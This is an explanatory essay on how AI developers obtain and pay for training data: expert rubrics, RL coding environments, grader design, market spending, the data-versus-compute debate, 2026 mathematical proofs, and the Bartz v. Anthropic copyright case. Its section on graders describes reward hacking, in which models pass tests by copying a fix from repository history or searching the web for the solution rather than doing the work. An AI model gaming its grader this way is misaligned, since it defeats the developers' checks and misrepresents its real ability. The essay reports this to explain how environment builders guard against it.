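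A rival that copies a published recipe still needs the raw pages and the chips to process them. Running FineWeb-Edu's classifier over 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 chip-hours. A recipe also doesn't replace licensed archives or scanned books. But the filtering choices themselves are easy to copy once published, which helps explain why developers often treat them as "closely guarded trade secrets", as Penedo and colleagues put it.

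## Expert work, practice environments and user data

A developer that learns a rival's settings for filtering web text can apply them to the same public pages, but most of the material developers use after pretraining has no public source. Experts write it, programmers build it, or a company records it as customers use its products. Kourabi and Patel (2026) say in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that pretraining had the whole internet to draw on, while most practice tasks must be built from scratch. They write for SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, and much of their account rests on the firm's own estimates.

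### Expert answers, comparisons and rubrics

The simplest kind of post-training data is a worked example. An accountant or a doctor, for instance, writes a request a client might make and a good answer to it. The developer trains the model to predict that answer token by token, much as in pretraining. This method, called supervised fine-tuning, needs only one good answer per request, but somebody has to produce each answer.

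Judging answers usually takes people less time than writing them. In a human comparison, a contractor reads two of the model's answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score *r* that fits those choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If two answers have equal scores, people should choose each about half the time. If answer A leads by one point, people should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. A reward model that predicts the contractors' choices well can score millions of new answers without them, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. But if contractors can't tell a sound legal argument from a merely plausible one, the reward model will learn to give both high scores.

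For professional work, developers hire specialists through firms such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake. According to Kourabi and Patel, the contracts typically last at least three months. The specialists design tasks, write the expected solutions, and decide what should earn points. Often they write a rubric, a checklist for scoring work that has no single right answer. A rubric for a tax return might give points for the correct filing status and the correct total, and deduct points for an invented expense. Another model can then check each attempt against the rubric. In January 2026 people still wrote most rubrics, although a few companies were trying to have models write them.

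OpenAI's GDPval, a test covering 44 occupations, gives an idea of what such tasks look like. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience helped create its tasks. One is to prepare a fictitious person's tax return, and another is to prepare slides for a presentation to a resort. Many of the tasks would take a person several hours.

### One coding task from start to finish

Worked examples and comparisons both require people to look at text. An RL environment is a simulated workplace where a model can practise thousands of times without anyone watching, because a grader scores each attempt automatically. Barber and Denain collected examples from the industry for Epoch AI. A model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates on a copy of Airbnb's website, or build a table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel. Mathematics and coding came first because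 their answers are easy to check, and coding environments were still the most in demand when Kourabi and Patel wrote.

Suppose an open-source program for handling dates crashes on 29 February. A programmer writes a fix, adds two tests that check leap years, and submits both in a pull request (a proposed change to the code), which the project's maintainers accept. This ordinary work supplies all the parts of a training task. An AI developer takes the code repository as it stood before the fix, gives the model a description of the crash, and keeps the new tests for the grader.

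The developer first has to check that the task works by installing the repository in a container, an isolated copy of a computer system with the right software, and running the tests twice. At least one test must fail without the programmer's fix, and all of them must pass with it. A task that meets these conditions has at least one solution, and its tests can detect it.

The model then makes several attempts, each in a fresh copy of the container, where it can open files, edit them and run commands. The attempts differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. When an attempt ends, the grader runs the tests and scores the attempt 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

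The scores now have to change the model. One common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares the attempts with one another:

adjustment for an attempt = its score − the average score of the group

Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores. If one attempt in eight passes, the average is 0.125. The successful attempt gets an adjustment of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. The algorithm makes the choices in the successful attempt more probable and those in the failures slightly less probable. It can't distinguish the edits and commands that mattered from those that didn't, so some useless steps also become more probable. Over many tasks, useful steps appear more often in successful attempts, and the adjustments to the other steps roughly cancel out.

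Developers also keep records of successful attempts at a task and use them as worked examples for later models. One founder told Barber and Denain that companies trailing the leaders were more interested in this use, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run and adding examples to a fine-tuning set is easy.

An item in SWE-bench, a public benchmark published in 2023, has the same form: a repository at a particular moment, a description of a problem, and tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. SWE-bench Verified, the version that human reviewers checked, has 500 items for testing finished models. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, nearly fifty times as many. A developer that trains on tens of thousands of such private tasks has in effect a training set for the public benchmark, which makes a high score on that benchmark harder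 to interpret.

Kourabi and Patel use an open project, SWE-rebench, to show how to make these tasks in bulk. It began with about 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 GitHub repositories whose licences allow reuse. The pipeline kept those that solved a described problem, changed more than one file and included tests. A language model then read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing it, and the tests were the final check. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one for every twenty pull requests.

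Another public project, SWE-smith, avoids this low yield by starting from working code and breaking it. For instance, a model introduces a subtle error into a function, or a program deletes a loop or swaps the two branches of a condition. If at least one existing test then fails, the damaged repository becomes a task. These bugs are less realistic than the ones people made, but one repository can supply many of them. Kourabi and Patel expect the leading companies to combine both methods and also apply them to private code. They believe some buyers now acquire failed start-ups just to get another private repository. If they are right, a rival could copy the whole pipeline and still lack the code to run it on.

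### Why tasks must be hard but solvable

If every attempt at a task gets the same score, the model does not change, though the developer has still paid for the computing. Each adjustment is based on an attempt's score minus the average, which is zero whether all eight attempts fail (0 − 0) or all eight pass (1 − 1).

The chance of a useful result depends on the pass rate *p* (the probability that a single attempt succeeds) and the number of attempts *n*. All attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n* and all succeed with probability *p*^*n*, so:

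P(mixed scores) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *p*^*n*

At a 2% pass rate, eight attempts all fail with probability 0.98^8, or about 85%. The chance that all eight pass is negligible, so the developer gets a mixed result only about 15% of the time. With 64 attempts, the chance of a mixed result rises to about 73%, but this takes eight times as much computing.

| Pass rate | Chance of mixed scores, 8 attempts | Chance of mixed scores, 64 attempts |
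| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 30% | 94% | more than 99.9% |
| 70% | 94% | more than 99.9% |
| 98% | 15% | 73% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

This fits what Barber and Denain heard from 18 people at start-ups that sell environments, leading AI companies and newer laboratories, nine in calls and nine in writing. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that no attempt solves may be impossible, for example because the description leaves out something that the tests require. A careful supplier has a second expert try to solve such a task without seeing the answer before keeping it.

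The right difficulty also changes during training. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the model may become able to solve the seemingly impossible ones as it improves on the others. A developer might drop a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%. By the formula, that task would still produce mixed scores nearly every time, so the developer would presumably drop it because the model has little left to gain from it. As models improve, existing tasks become less useful and developers need harder ones. The supplier has to know what current models can almost do, and one researcher thought that a heavy user of AI coding tools might judge this better than an AI researcher would.

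### Graders that models can cheat

Reward hacking occurs when a model passes a grader's test without doing the work. The people Barber and Denain interviewed cited resistance to reward hacking more consistently than any other mark of a good environment. In one example of reward hacking, a developer forgets to delete later changes from a repository's history, and a model can look up the programmer's fix and copy it. In other cases, a model with web access searches for the solution.

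A single flaw can ruin a task because the update rewards every success equally. Suppose that in 64 attempts, one solves the date problem honestly and two copy the fix from the repository's history. The average score is 3/64, or about 0.05, and all three successes get the same adjustment of about +0.95, so two thirds of the reinforcement goes to copying. Copying also works on every other task with the same flaw, while the honest solution works only on this bug, so more attempts will probably copy in the next round, and the rising pass rate will look like learning. Once every attempt copies, the scores are all equal and the task no longer changes the model, but by then the model has learned to search for answers instead of fixing code.

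Developers most need hard tasks, but these are also the most vulnerable to cheating, because models rarely solve them honestly and even occasional cheating can produce more passing answers than honest work does. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check that a grader can't be cheated. Interviewees still ranked cheating as the top problem, although models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

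A grader can also overrate honest solutions. Many different code changes may pass the same tests, including clumsy ones that an experienced engineer would reject. A rubric can account for good design, but another model then assigns the score, and that model has its own weaknesses.

Some suppliers are also careless. One researcher complained that many website copies are too buggy to use for training. Experts who write tasks may secretly have a language model write them instead. One founder said the industry's main bottleneck is maintaining quality while producing more tasks, and that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work.

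### Records of how customers use a product

A company with many users has a cheaper source of realistic work. A programmer who accepts, edits or deletes a suggested change is in effect judging it, so the company does not have to pay a contractor to do so. Kourabi and Patel say that records of these choices allowed Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of AI coding tools, to train competitive models of their own without a leading laboratory's resources. The two companies also did not have to pretrain a model from scratch. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile written for investors, notes that Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

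Google could probably gain the most here. It owns Docs, Sheets, Gmail and Maps, so it doesn't need to build imitations of them, and its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people work in them. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel thought that Google had not yet used data on this behaviour to train Gemini on those applications, and that internal politics was a bigger obstacle than technology.

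The terms for training on customers' conversations depend mainly on the type of account. OpenAI may train on chats in the personal versions of ChatGPT unless the user turns this off. Since March 2023 it has not trained on data developers send through its API unless they agree. In August 2025 Anthropic introduced consumer terms that allowed it to train on chats and coding sessions from personal accounts if the user left the training setting on, and to keep that material for up to five years. The change did not apply to business accounts. Google also has separate terms for businesses and for its consumer Gemini app, where it can use chats to improve its models depending on the user's settings. Cursor may train on users' code and prompts if they leave its privacy mode off.

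These terms exclude much of the material that would be most useful. According to Sacra, customers who each spent at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026 accounted for 74% of Anthropic's revenue. Nearly all of them must be businesses, so most paid professional use of Claude probably falls under contracts that rule out training by default. Anthropic therefore has a reason to pay for simulated offices even though real offices already use Claude.

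Partnerships offer a way around the problem. Anthropic works with Benchling, whose software biologists use to plan and record experiments, and OpenAI works with the shopping platform Shopify and the payments company Stripe. The terms are not public, but Barber and Denain think it likely that such partners often help create environments or tasks. A company knows the unusual cases in its own software better than an outsider copying it.

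### What a thousand tasks cost

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. Two founders independently said that a customer pays four to five times as much if the supplier agrees not to sell the same tasks to anyone else. Mechanize, a start-up that builds coding environments, estimates that a developer also spends about $2,400 on compute for training on each task.

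The table shows the cost of 1,000 tasks, assuming the usual price range applies to tasks the supplier can also sell to others.

| Cost of 1,000 tasks | At $200 each | At $2,000 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks, not exclusive | $0.2 million | $2 million |
| Tasks, exclusive | $0.8–1 million | $8–10 million |
| Compute to train on them | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Total, not exclusive | $2.6 million | $4.4 million |
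| Total, exclusive | $3.2–3.4 million | $10.4–12.4 million |

Data makes up about 8% of the combined cost of data and compute for the cheapest shared tasks and about 80% for the most expensive exclusive ones. The compute figure deserves some caution because Mechanize sells environments and benefits if buyers think cheap tasks waste compute. The reasoning is still sound, since a broken $200 task can use twelve times its price in compute before anyone notices, so paying more for a well-checked task may save money overall.

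The environment can add to the cost. A coding environment usually holds a single task, and setting up its repository costs relatively little. A copy of a website costs about $20,000 and can support hundreds of tasks, while a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack may cost around $300,000. Using five environments for a batch of 1,000 tasks would add $100,000 at the lower price and $1.5 million at the higher one. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. At $20,000 each, every hundred would cost $2 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models.

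SemiAnalysis believes Anthropic works with more than a dozen companies that build practice environments and is often a new company's first customer, perhaps hoping that competition between suppliers will lower prices. OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall, and it is building its own team to avoid paying suppliers' profit margins. Barber and Denain give secrecy as another reason to bring the work in-house, because a supplier asked for thousands of accounting tasks learns what the next model is meant to be good at.

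### Spending on data and on compute

The best recent figures on the size of this market come from Mercor. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which draws on the company's financial documents, reports gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the first-half revenue, or roughly $559 million, came from AI model developers. Mercor names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its largest customers.

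Gross revenue is everything that customers pay, including the money Mercor passes on to its experts. About two thirds goes to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. On that basis, model developers and Mercor's other customers paid for about $400 million of expert work through this one company in six months.

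Growth has continued since then, though the later figures are of a different kind. Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody said that annualized revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, had passed $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Sacra estimates it at $3 billion for the end of October. Mercor grew even though it lost Meta's business because of a data breach earlier in the year (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

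Figures for its competitors are older and less certain. Kourabi and Patel put Surge's annualized revenue at close to $1 billion in January 2026. Scale AI, formerly one of the largest suppliers, took in more than $1.4 billion in 2024. Meta then absorbed most of the company, and several other developers largely stopped buying from it because they did not want Meta to see what data they requested. More than 35 start-ups sell RL environments, and most of them have fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers.

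The leading developers spend far more on computing. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 ahead of a planned stock-market listing. The headline figure in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) comes from that filing and covers the first half of the year. All model developers together paid Mercor about 6% of that amount in the same six months. According to Sacra, an amended filing put Anthropic's total for the first nine months at $18.808 billion. Neither EconoTimes nor Sacra gives an amount for training data.

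Barber and Denain cite the best-known figure for Anthropic's data spending. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. One billion dollars is about 5% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2026. However, Anthropic may not have spent the amount it discussed, and the compute figure includes the cost of running Claude for customers, so data would be a larger share of spending on training alone.

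The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* reports that OpenAI forecast training costs alone of more than $9 billion for 2025 and up to $19 billion for 2026. Mercor's annualized revenue in June and Surge's in January add up to about $3 billion a year, which is about a sixth of OpenAI's 2026 forecast but comes from many customers. These comparisons leave out what developers spend on their own data teams, text licences and computing for synthetic data, so the true share of data is larger by an unknown amount.

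Data thus looks like a small expense beside compute, although a batch of good tasks can cost nearly as much as the compute to train on it. Both can be true because developers also need chips for pretraining, experiments and serving customers. If tasks cost $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000, and by Mechanize's estimate training on them would take another $1.2 billion of compute. If they cost $200 each, the same money would buy five million, which would need $12 billion of compute, more than OpenAI expected to spend on all its training in 2025.

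## Two views of what drives progress: better data or more computing power

Developers spend far more on chips than on training data, and people who credit AI progress mainly to computing power cite this as evidence. Others believe that most of the recent improvement came from better data, and that researchers have wrongly credited it to other causes.

### The case for data

Forecasters often attribute AI progress to growth in training compute and to "algorithmic progress", which covers all the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of this algorithmic progress comes from better data. A developer that filters its text better or buys better practice problems gets a higher score from the same compute, and anyone who counts only arithmetic operations will attribute the gain to a better algorithm. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula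 for ImageNet had the same weakness, since it included the number of images but not their quality.

Millidge's main example compares two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 and Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. He considers their designs and training setups practically identical, yet Qwen3 is far better. He attributes this almost entirely to the data. Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions like those in benchmarks, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. He expects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on these.

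Qwen3's corpus was also bigger, though, and training on a bigger corpus takes more compute at the same model size, so the example doesn't fully separate the effects of better data and more compute. Millidge says he is arguing from experience, without detailed evidence. To separate the causes better, he proposed training an old and a new model design on an old and a new corpus, with compute fixed, to see which change helps more. Patel and Han ran a small version of this experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data*.

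Jack Morris draws a similar conclusion from the history of the field in *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, a 2025 essay republished by the magazine Freethink. He counts four breakthroughs since 2012 and points out that their methods were old. For example, the usual pretraining objective goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the main family of reinforcement-learning methods goes back to 1992. In his account, each breakthrough was the first large-scale use of a new source of data.

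| Breakthrough | Data source it opened |
| --- | --- |
| Deep neural networks (2012) | ImageNet |
| Transformers, the network design behind most language models (2017) | Text from the web |
| Training on human judgments (2022) | People's opinions of what makes a good answer |
| Reasoning models (2024) | Programs that can check an answer, such as calculators and compilers |

Morris thinks researchers would have found another network that could learn from the web if nobody had invented the transformer. His evidence is a project in which researchers spent about a year adjusting a rival design and got roughly the same performance as a transformer trained on the same data. He concludes that a dataset limits how much any model can learn from it.

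Two designs that perform equally well on one dataset are weak evidence for such a general limit. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet beat the runner-up by a wide margin even when it trained only on the images that every team had. AlexNet needed those images, but they gave it no advantage over its rivals. The history gives much stronger support to the claim that breakthroughs need new data than to the claim that new data is enough to produce them.

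In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face argues more specifically that AI's uneven abilities follow the supply of data. Early language models wrote good recipes and advertisements, which are abundant on the web, but were poor at programming and mathematics. Programming improved first. GitHub holds both finished code and the history of how people wrote it, including discussions of what went wrong and about 500 million accepted pull requests a year. In mathematics, developers searched the web for university exercises and other good sources, then added synthetic problems. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math, a specialised model, accumulated up to a trillion tokens this way.

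Von Werra's contrasting case is laboratory science. Published papers report results, but very little of the work behind them reaches the web, such as designing experiments, finding out why some failed, and arguing with colleagues about the measurements. A model can't easily generate the missing records, because checking a claim about a chemical reaction may require someone to run the reaction. Von Werra expects science to remain a weak spot until laboratories record more of this work or build good simulations. His general position is that "if we had superhuman data, we would train superhuman models by now."

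### The case for computing power

The opposing view goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps for a while and then stops helping, and as computing gets cheaper, a more general method overtakes their program.

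In chess, many researchers tried to encode what strong players understand, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of positions. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two kinds of method that keep improving as computing grows. His examples of learning include self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, so more computing produces more games and nobody has to collect them.

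Morris suggests that the real message of Sutton's essay may be indifference to new ideas, and that data is what matters. Sutton does distrust ingenious hand-built methods, but he says computation is what matters in the long run and mentions large training sets only in passing. He also wants AI systems that can make discoveries rather than contain what people have already discovered. By that standard, paying accountants to write model answers and rubrics looks like the kind of shortcut he warned against.

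Millidge also compares the expert-data industry to the expert systems of earlier decades, which were programs that followed rules supplied by specialists. He thinks the need for so much of this work is a sign that models still lack some central ability to learn. But a company that keeps finding skills its models lack, and keeps building the data to teach them, might still automate a great deal of work, even if the process is slow, expensive and inelegant. The learning algorithm also stays general, because an accountant's knowledge, for example, goes into the training examples and not into the program.

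The current compute view starts from the observation that many organisations can download good public text, but only a few can afford to train a model at the largest scale. Much of the research on model design made that scale possible by removing many of the obstacles that can arise as models and clusters of chips grow, such as unstable training, memory shortages and severe slowdowns. Patel and Han make this point and add that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text.

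Some methods also pay off only at scale, which small experiments can miss. To take invented numbers, suppose a model's error is proportional to *C*^−0.10 with an old method and to *C*^−0.12 with a new one, where *C* is training compute measured in multiples of a small test run. The methods tie at *C* = 1. To match the new method at a larger *C*, the old one needs *C*^1.2, so:

compute multiplier of the new method = *C*^1.2 / *C* = *C*^0.2

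The multiplier is about 2.5 at 100 times the test run's compute and about 16 at a million times. Researchers who compared the two methods only at the size of the test run would see no gain, and might credit data with nearly all the progress.

The argument from spending is harder to assess. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's performance is proportional to *D*^*α* × *C*^*β*, where *D* is the amount of data and *C* the amount of compute, and that each has a fixed price. The best way to divide a budget between data and compute is then in the ratio *α* to *β*. If a developer that divides its budget this way spends 5% on data, a 1% increase in data improves the model about one nineteenth as much as a 1% increase in compute. The low share of spending on data is therefore some evidence that developers expect more from compute than from data.

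But these assumptions fit the industry badly. Public web text costs almost nothing to copy, and developers get records of customers' work as a by-product of selling to them. Developers record the cost of generating synthetic text as compute. Suppliers of practice tasks also struggle to produce more without losing quality, so a developer may be unable to buy as much good data as it wants. Developers can therefore spend little on data they could not do without, and that spending alone doesn't show how much worse their models would be with poorer data.

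### Whether the 2026 proofs show generalization

Targeted data might raise benchmark scores without making a model much more capable. Ai2 and Nvidia both got large gains from practice questions modelled on the training sets of benchmarks. Von Werra warns that a model can overfit to the type and format of a benchmark's questions, which he says is why some models score well but disappoint their users. He even writes that there are "no notable signs of generalization", meaning that models do well on tasks they trained on but tend to fail on new ones. Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of this, because no training corpus contains the solutions.

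In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A simple square grid gives about 2*n* pairs, because each point has four neighbours and each pair uses two points. Erdős did better by choosing a distance that more pairs share. On a grid of whole-number points, each point away from the edges has 12 others at distance 5, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes those distances one unit and gives about 6*n* pairs. With larger, carefully chosen distances, the count grows slightly faster than *n*, and for decades most mathematicians believed that no arrangement could do much better.

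The model proved that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangements have at least *n*^(1+*δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed number above zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that *δ* can be 0.014. The proof replaces Erdős's grid with richer number systems from algebraic number theory. Specialists knew these tools well but were surprised that they applied to a question about points in a plane. Mathematicians had generally expected the opposite answer, so the model could not have reached this one by repeating what they had written. OpenAI (2026) adds in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* that this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not specially trained for mathematics or set up for this problem.

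One success could be a lucky match between a problem and a model, but hundreds are harder to explain that way. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by what it calls an internal frontier model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that its results spanned most broad areas of mathematics. A typical result used very roughly $100 to $1,000 of compute. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, and most of the others were general proofs.

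The most striking result in that release concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a strip where the real part runs from 0 to 1, and the hypothesis puts them all on the centre line, at 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none lies below 1/8 either, so the proof ruled out zeros in a quarter of the strip, whereas earlier mathematicians had ruled them out only in a narrowing sliver. Leech and colleagues are less impressed by the proof's originality, since the paper presenting it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Human experts have since worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

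Six weeks later, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs checked the logic. Rubinstein ran his own checks and also confirmed a more general version of the result (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

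According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need either a new kind of mathematics or a new link between separate areas. Alpöge supplied part of that himself. In his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he describes steering the work towards a setting where two ideas from a simpler problem might combine, and says Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. His contribution makes the proof weaker evidence than OpenAI's May result of what a model can do alone, but Claude's part still went well beyond anything a benchmark had prepared it for.

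Taken literally, von Werra's statement is now wrong. When he wrote it, the hardest mathematics he could discuss was olympiad problems, which have known solutions. Models have since solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. A narrower version of his statement still stands, because all these successes are in mathematics, a field where developers had deliberately collected and generated a great deal of data. They show that a model can go far beyond its examples in such a field, but not that it can do so where examples are scarce.

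OpenAI describes its May model as general-purpose, which rules out a system built only for mathematics. But a general model may still have been trained on a huge number of mathematical problems. Judging how far a model has generalized requires knowing how close its training came to the test, and OpenAI hasn't published the corpus or the practice tasks.

### Fields where a computer can check the answer

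People who hold the data view can reply that they would expect this to happen in mathematics. Von Werra explains that when a program can verify results, a developer can have a model produce many attempts and keep the correct ones as training data. Lean checks proofs in this way, as tests check code. He writes that the remaining hard problems are those where data are sparse, private or impossible to verify. Morris predicted in 2025 that researchers would spend that year and the next looking for everything that a program could check. By his account, the proofs of 2026 came from working through the fourth source in his list and did not require a fifth.

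The reply is good, but the model still has to generalize. A checker can only reward solutions the model has already found, so the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Nobody could have trained a model on correct proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, so whatever Claude contributed must have carried over from easier problems.

The reply also brings the two views much closer together. In a field with a reliable checker, a developer can turn computing power into training data, since each attempt uses compute and the checker supplies the label. Sutton's self-play works the same way, with the rules of the game as the checker. Whether data or compute drove progress in such a field may not have a clear answer, because most of the new data was produced using compute. The supply of problems and the quality of the checker still matter, and people have to provide at least some of both.

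The two views also differ on tasks for which no checker exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of advanced AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to generalize to anything "you can definitely test", including AI research. Williams raises the possibility that this ability doesn't reach far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. If the data view is right, models will improve at such tasks mainly when somebody records how people do them well, whereas under the compute view larger models should improve even without new records. Closed training data makes this hard to test too, because an outsider who sees a model get better at planning weddings can't tell whether its developer bought a thousand wedding-planning tasks.

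### Three claims about data that people run together

The arguments for the data view mostly support the claim that data matter. Some people also conclude from them that private data matter more than public data and that open benchmark datasets no longer matter, but each of these claims needs separate evidence.

The first claim is well supported. Supporters of the compute view accept that a model needs suitable training data, and the open filtering experiments showed how much the choice of text affects a model's scores. The two sides disagree about how much of total progress that choice explains.

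Showing that private data matter more than public data would require training the same model with the same compute on a leading company's corpus and on the best public one, which no outsider can do. Patel and Han tested only public corpora, so their result bears on the first claim but not on this one. Von Werra's two success stories suggest the opposite, because the raw material for both was largely public. Programming data came from GitHub and mathematics data came from the web. His third case better supports the importance of private data. If the useful records of laboratory work are held by companies and research groups, a developer that obtains them will have data that nobody can download. The same is true of expert-written tasks in law or accounting. Private data may therefore matter most in fields that the public web covers badly, and much less in the fields where AI has advanced furthest.

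Open benchmark datasets are no longer the training set that all the leading competitors share, but they still matter in other ways. Developers turn benchmark questions into practice problems, and von Werra notes that they also use benchmarks to find gaps, which they then fill with new data. A public test can therefore influence a private corpus that the test's makers will never see. OpenAI found its geometry result while testing a model on a collection of problems that Erdős had posed. Alpöge's proof builds on Mathlib, a public library of computer-checked mathematics, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used the library's own statement of the Riemann hypothesis to confirm within a day what he had proved. They did not need to know anything about the data that Anthropic had used to train Claude.

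## The case for keeping training data closed and the case for opening it

Outsiders could settle much of the argument about data and compute by training models on the leading companies' corpora, but the companies have several reasons not to publish them. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4's dataset. Contracts and promises to users also restrict what developers can release. Another reason, which companies seldom mention in public, is the risk of lawsuits. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one over pirated books.

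### Competition

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the decision to withhold details of GPT-4 in an interview with The Verge in March 2023. He said that nearly the whole company had worked for a long time to produce the model and that many other companies wanted to do the same. Asked about the corpus, he said that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the model's size. He added that competition was still a more important reason than safety, though he expected that to change.

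A filtering recipe like Hugging Face's, which took about 80,000 chip-hours of experiments, is expensive to develop but can be copied cheaply. If rivals could copy every improvement for free, companies would have less reason to fund new ones. The prices of practice tasks suggest how much developers value exclusivity. A customer who pays four or five times the usual price to keep a task from competitors is spending at least three quarters of the money on exclusivity.

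Critics reply that secrecy protects the company but harms the public. Patent law handles a similar problem by giving inventors about 20 years of protection in return for a published description, whereas a company can keep a trade secret forever. Meanwhile, developers repeat experiments their rivals have already tried.

The competition argument is stronger for some kinds of data than for others. Hugging Face's experiments would have cost about $240,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, which a leading company could easily afford to give away. But a thousand exclusive tasks can cost $10 million, and anyone who obtained the files could train on them immediately.

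### Bartz v. Anthropic

Copyright owners can use a published list of sources as evidence, and Bartz v. Anthropic is the best-documented example of the danger. The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued in August 2024, after Anthropic copied their books for training. The facts below come from Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

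Anthropic built a central library of books, and its engineers chose training material from it.

| Source of the books | When Anthropic obtained them | Copies | Was keeping them in the library fair use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Books3, a pirated collection | January or February 2021 | 196,640 | No |
| Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library | June 2021 | At least 5 million | No |
| Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) | July 2022 | At least 2 million | No |
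| Printed books, bought and scanned | From 2024 | Millions | Yes |

Anthropic could have bought books from the start, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog". For legal reasons, the company later became less keen to train on its pirated copies, but it kept them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse, and instead bought printed books in bulk, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

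Anthropic's engineers compared training mixes that used different subsets of the library. The company became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model, and it came to value well-written ones most. Alsup thought Anthropic could have managed without them, but only by spending more on alternatives such as staff writers and extra computing. These details of how a frontier company chooses its training text are public only because Anthropic was sued.

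The outcome of the case depended on fair use, the rule in US law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Copying for a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative use, is more likely to qualify.

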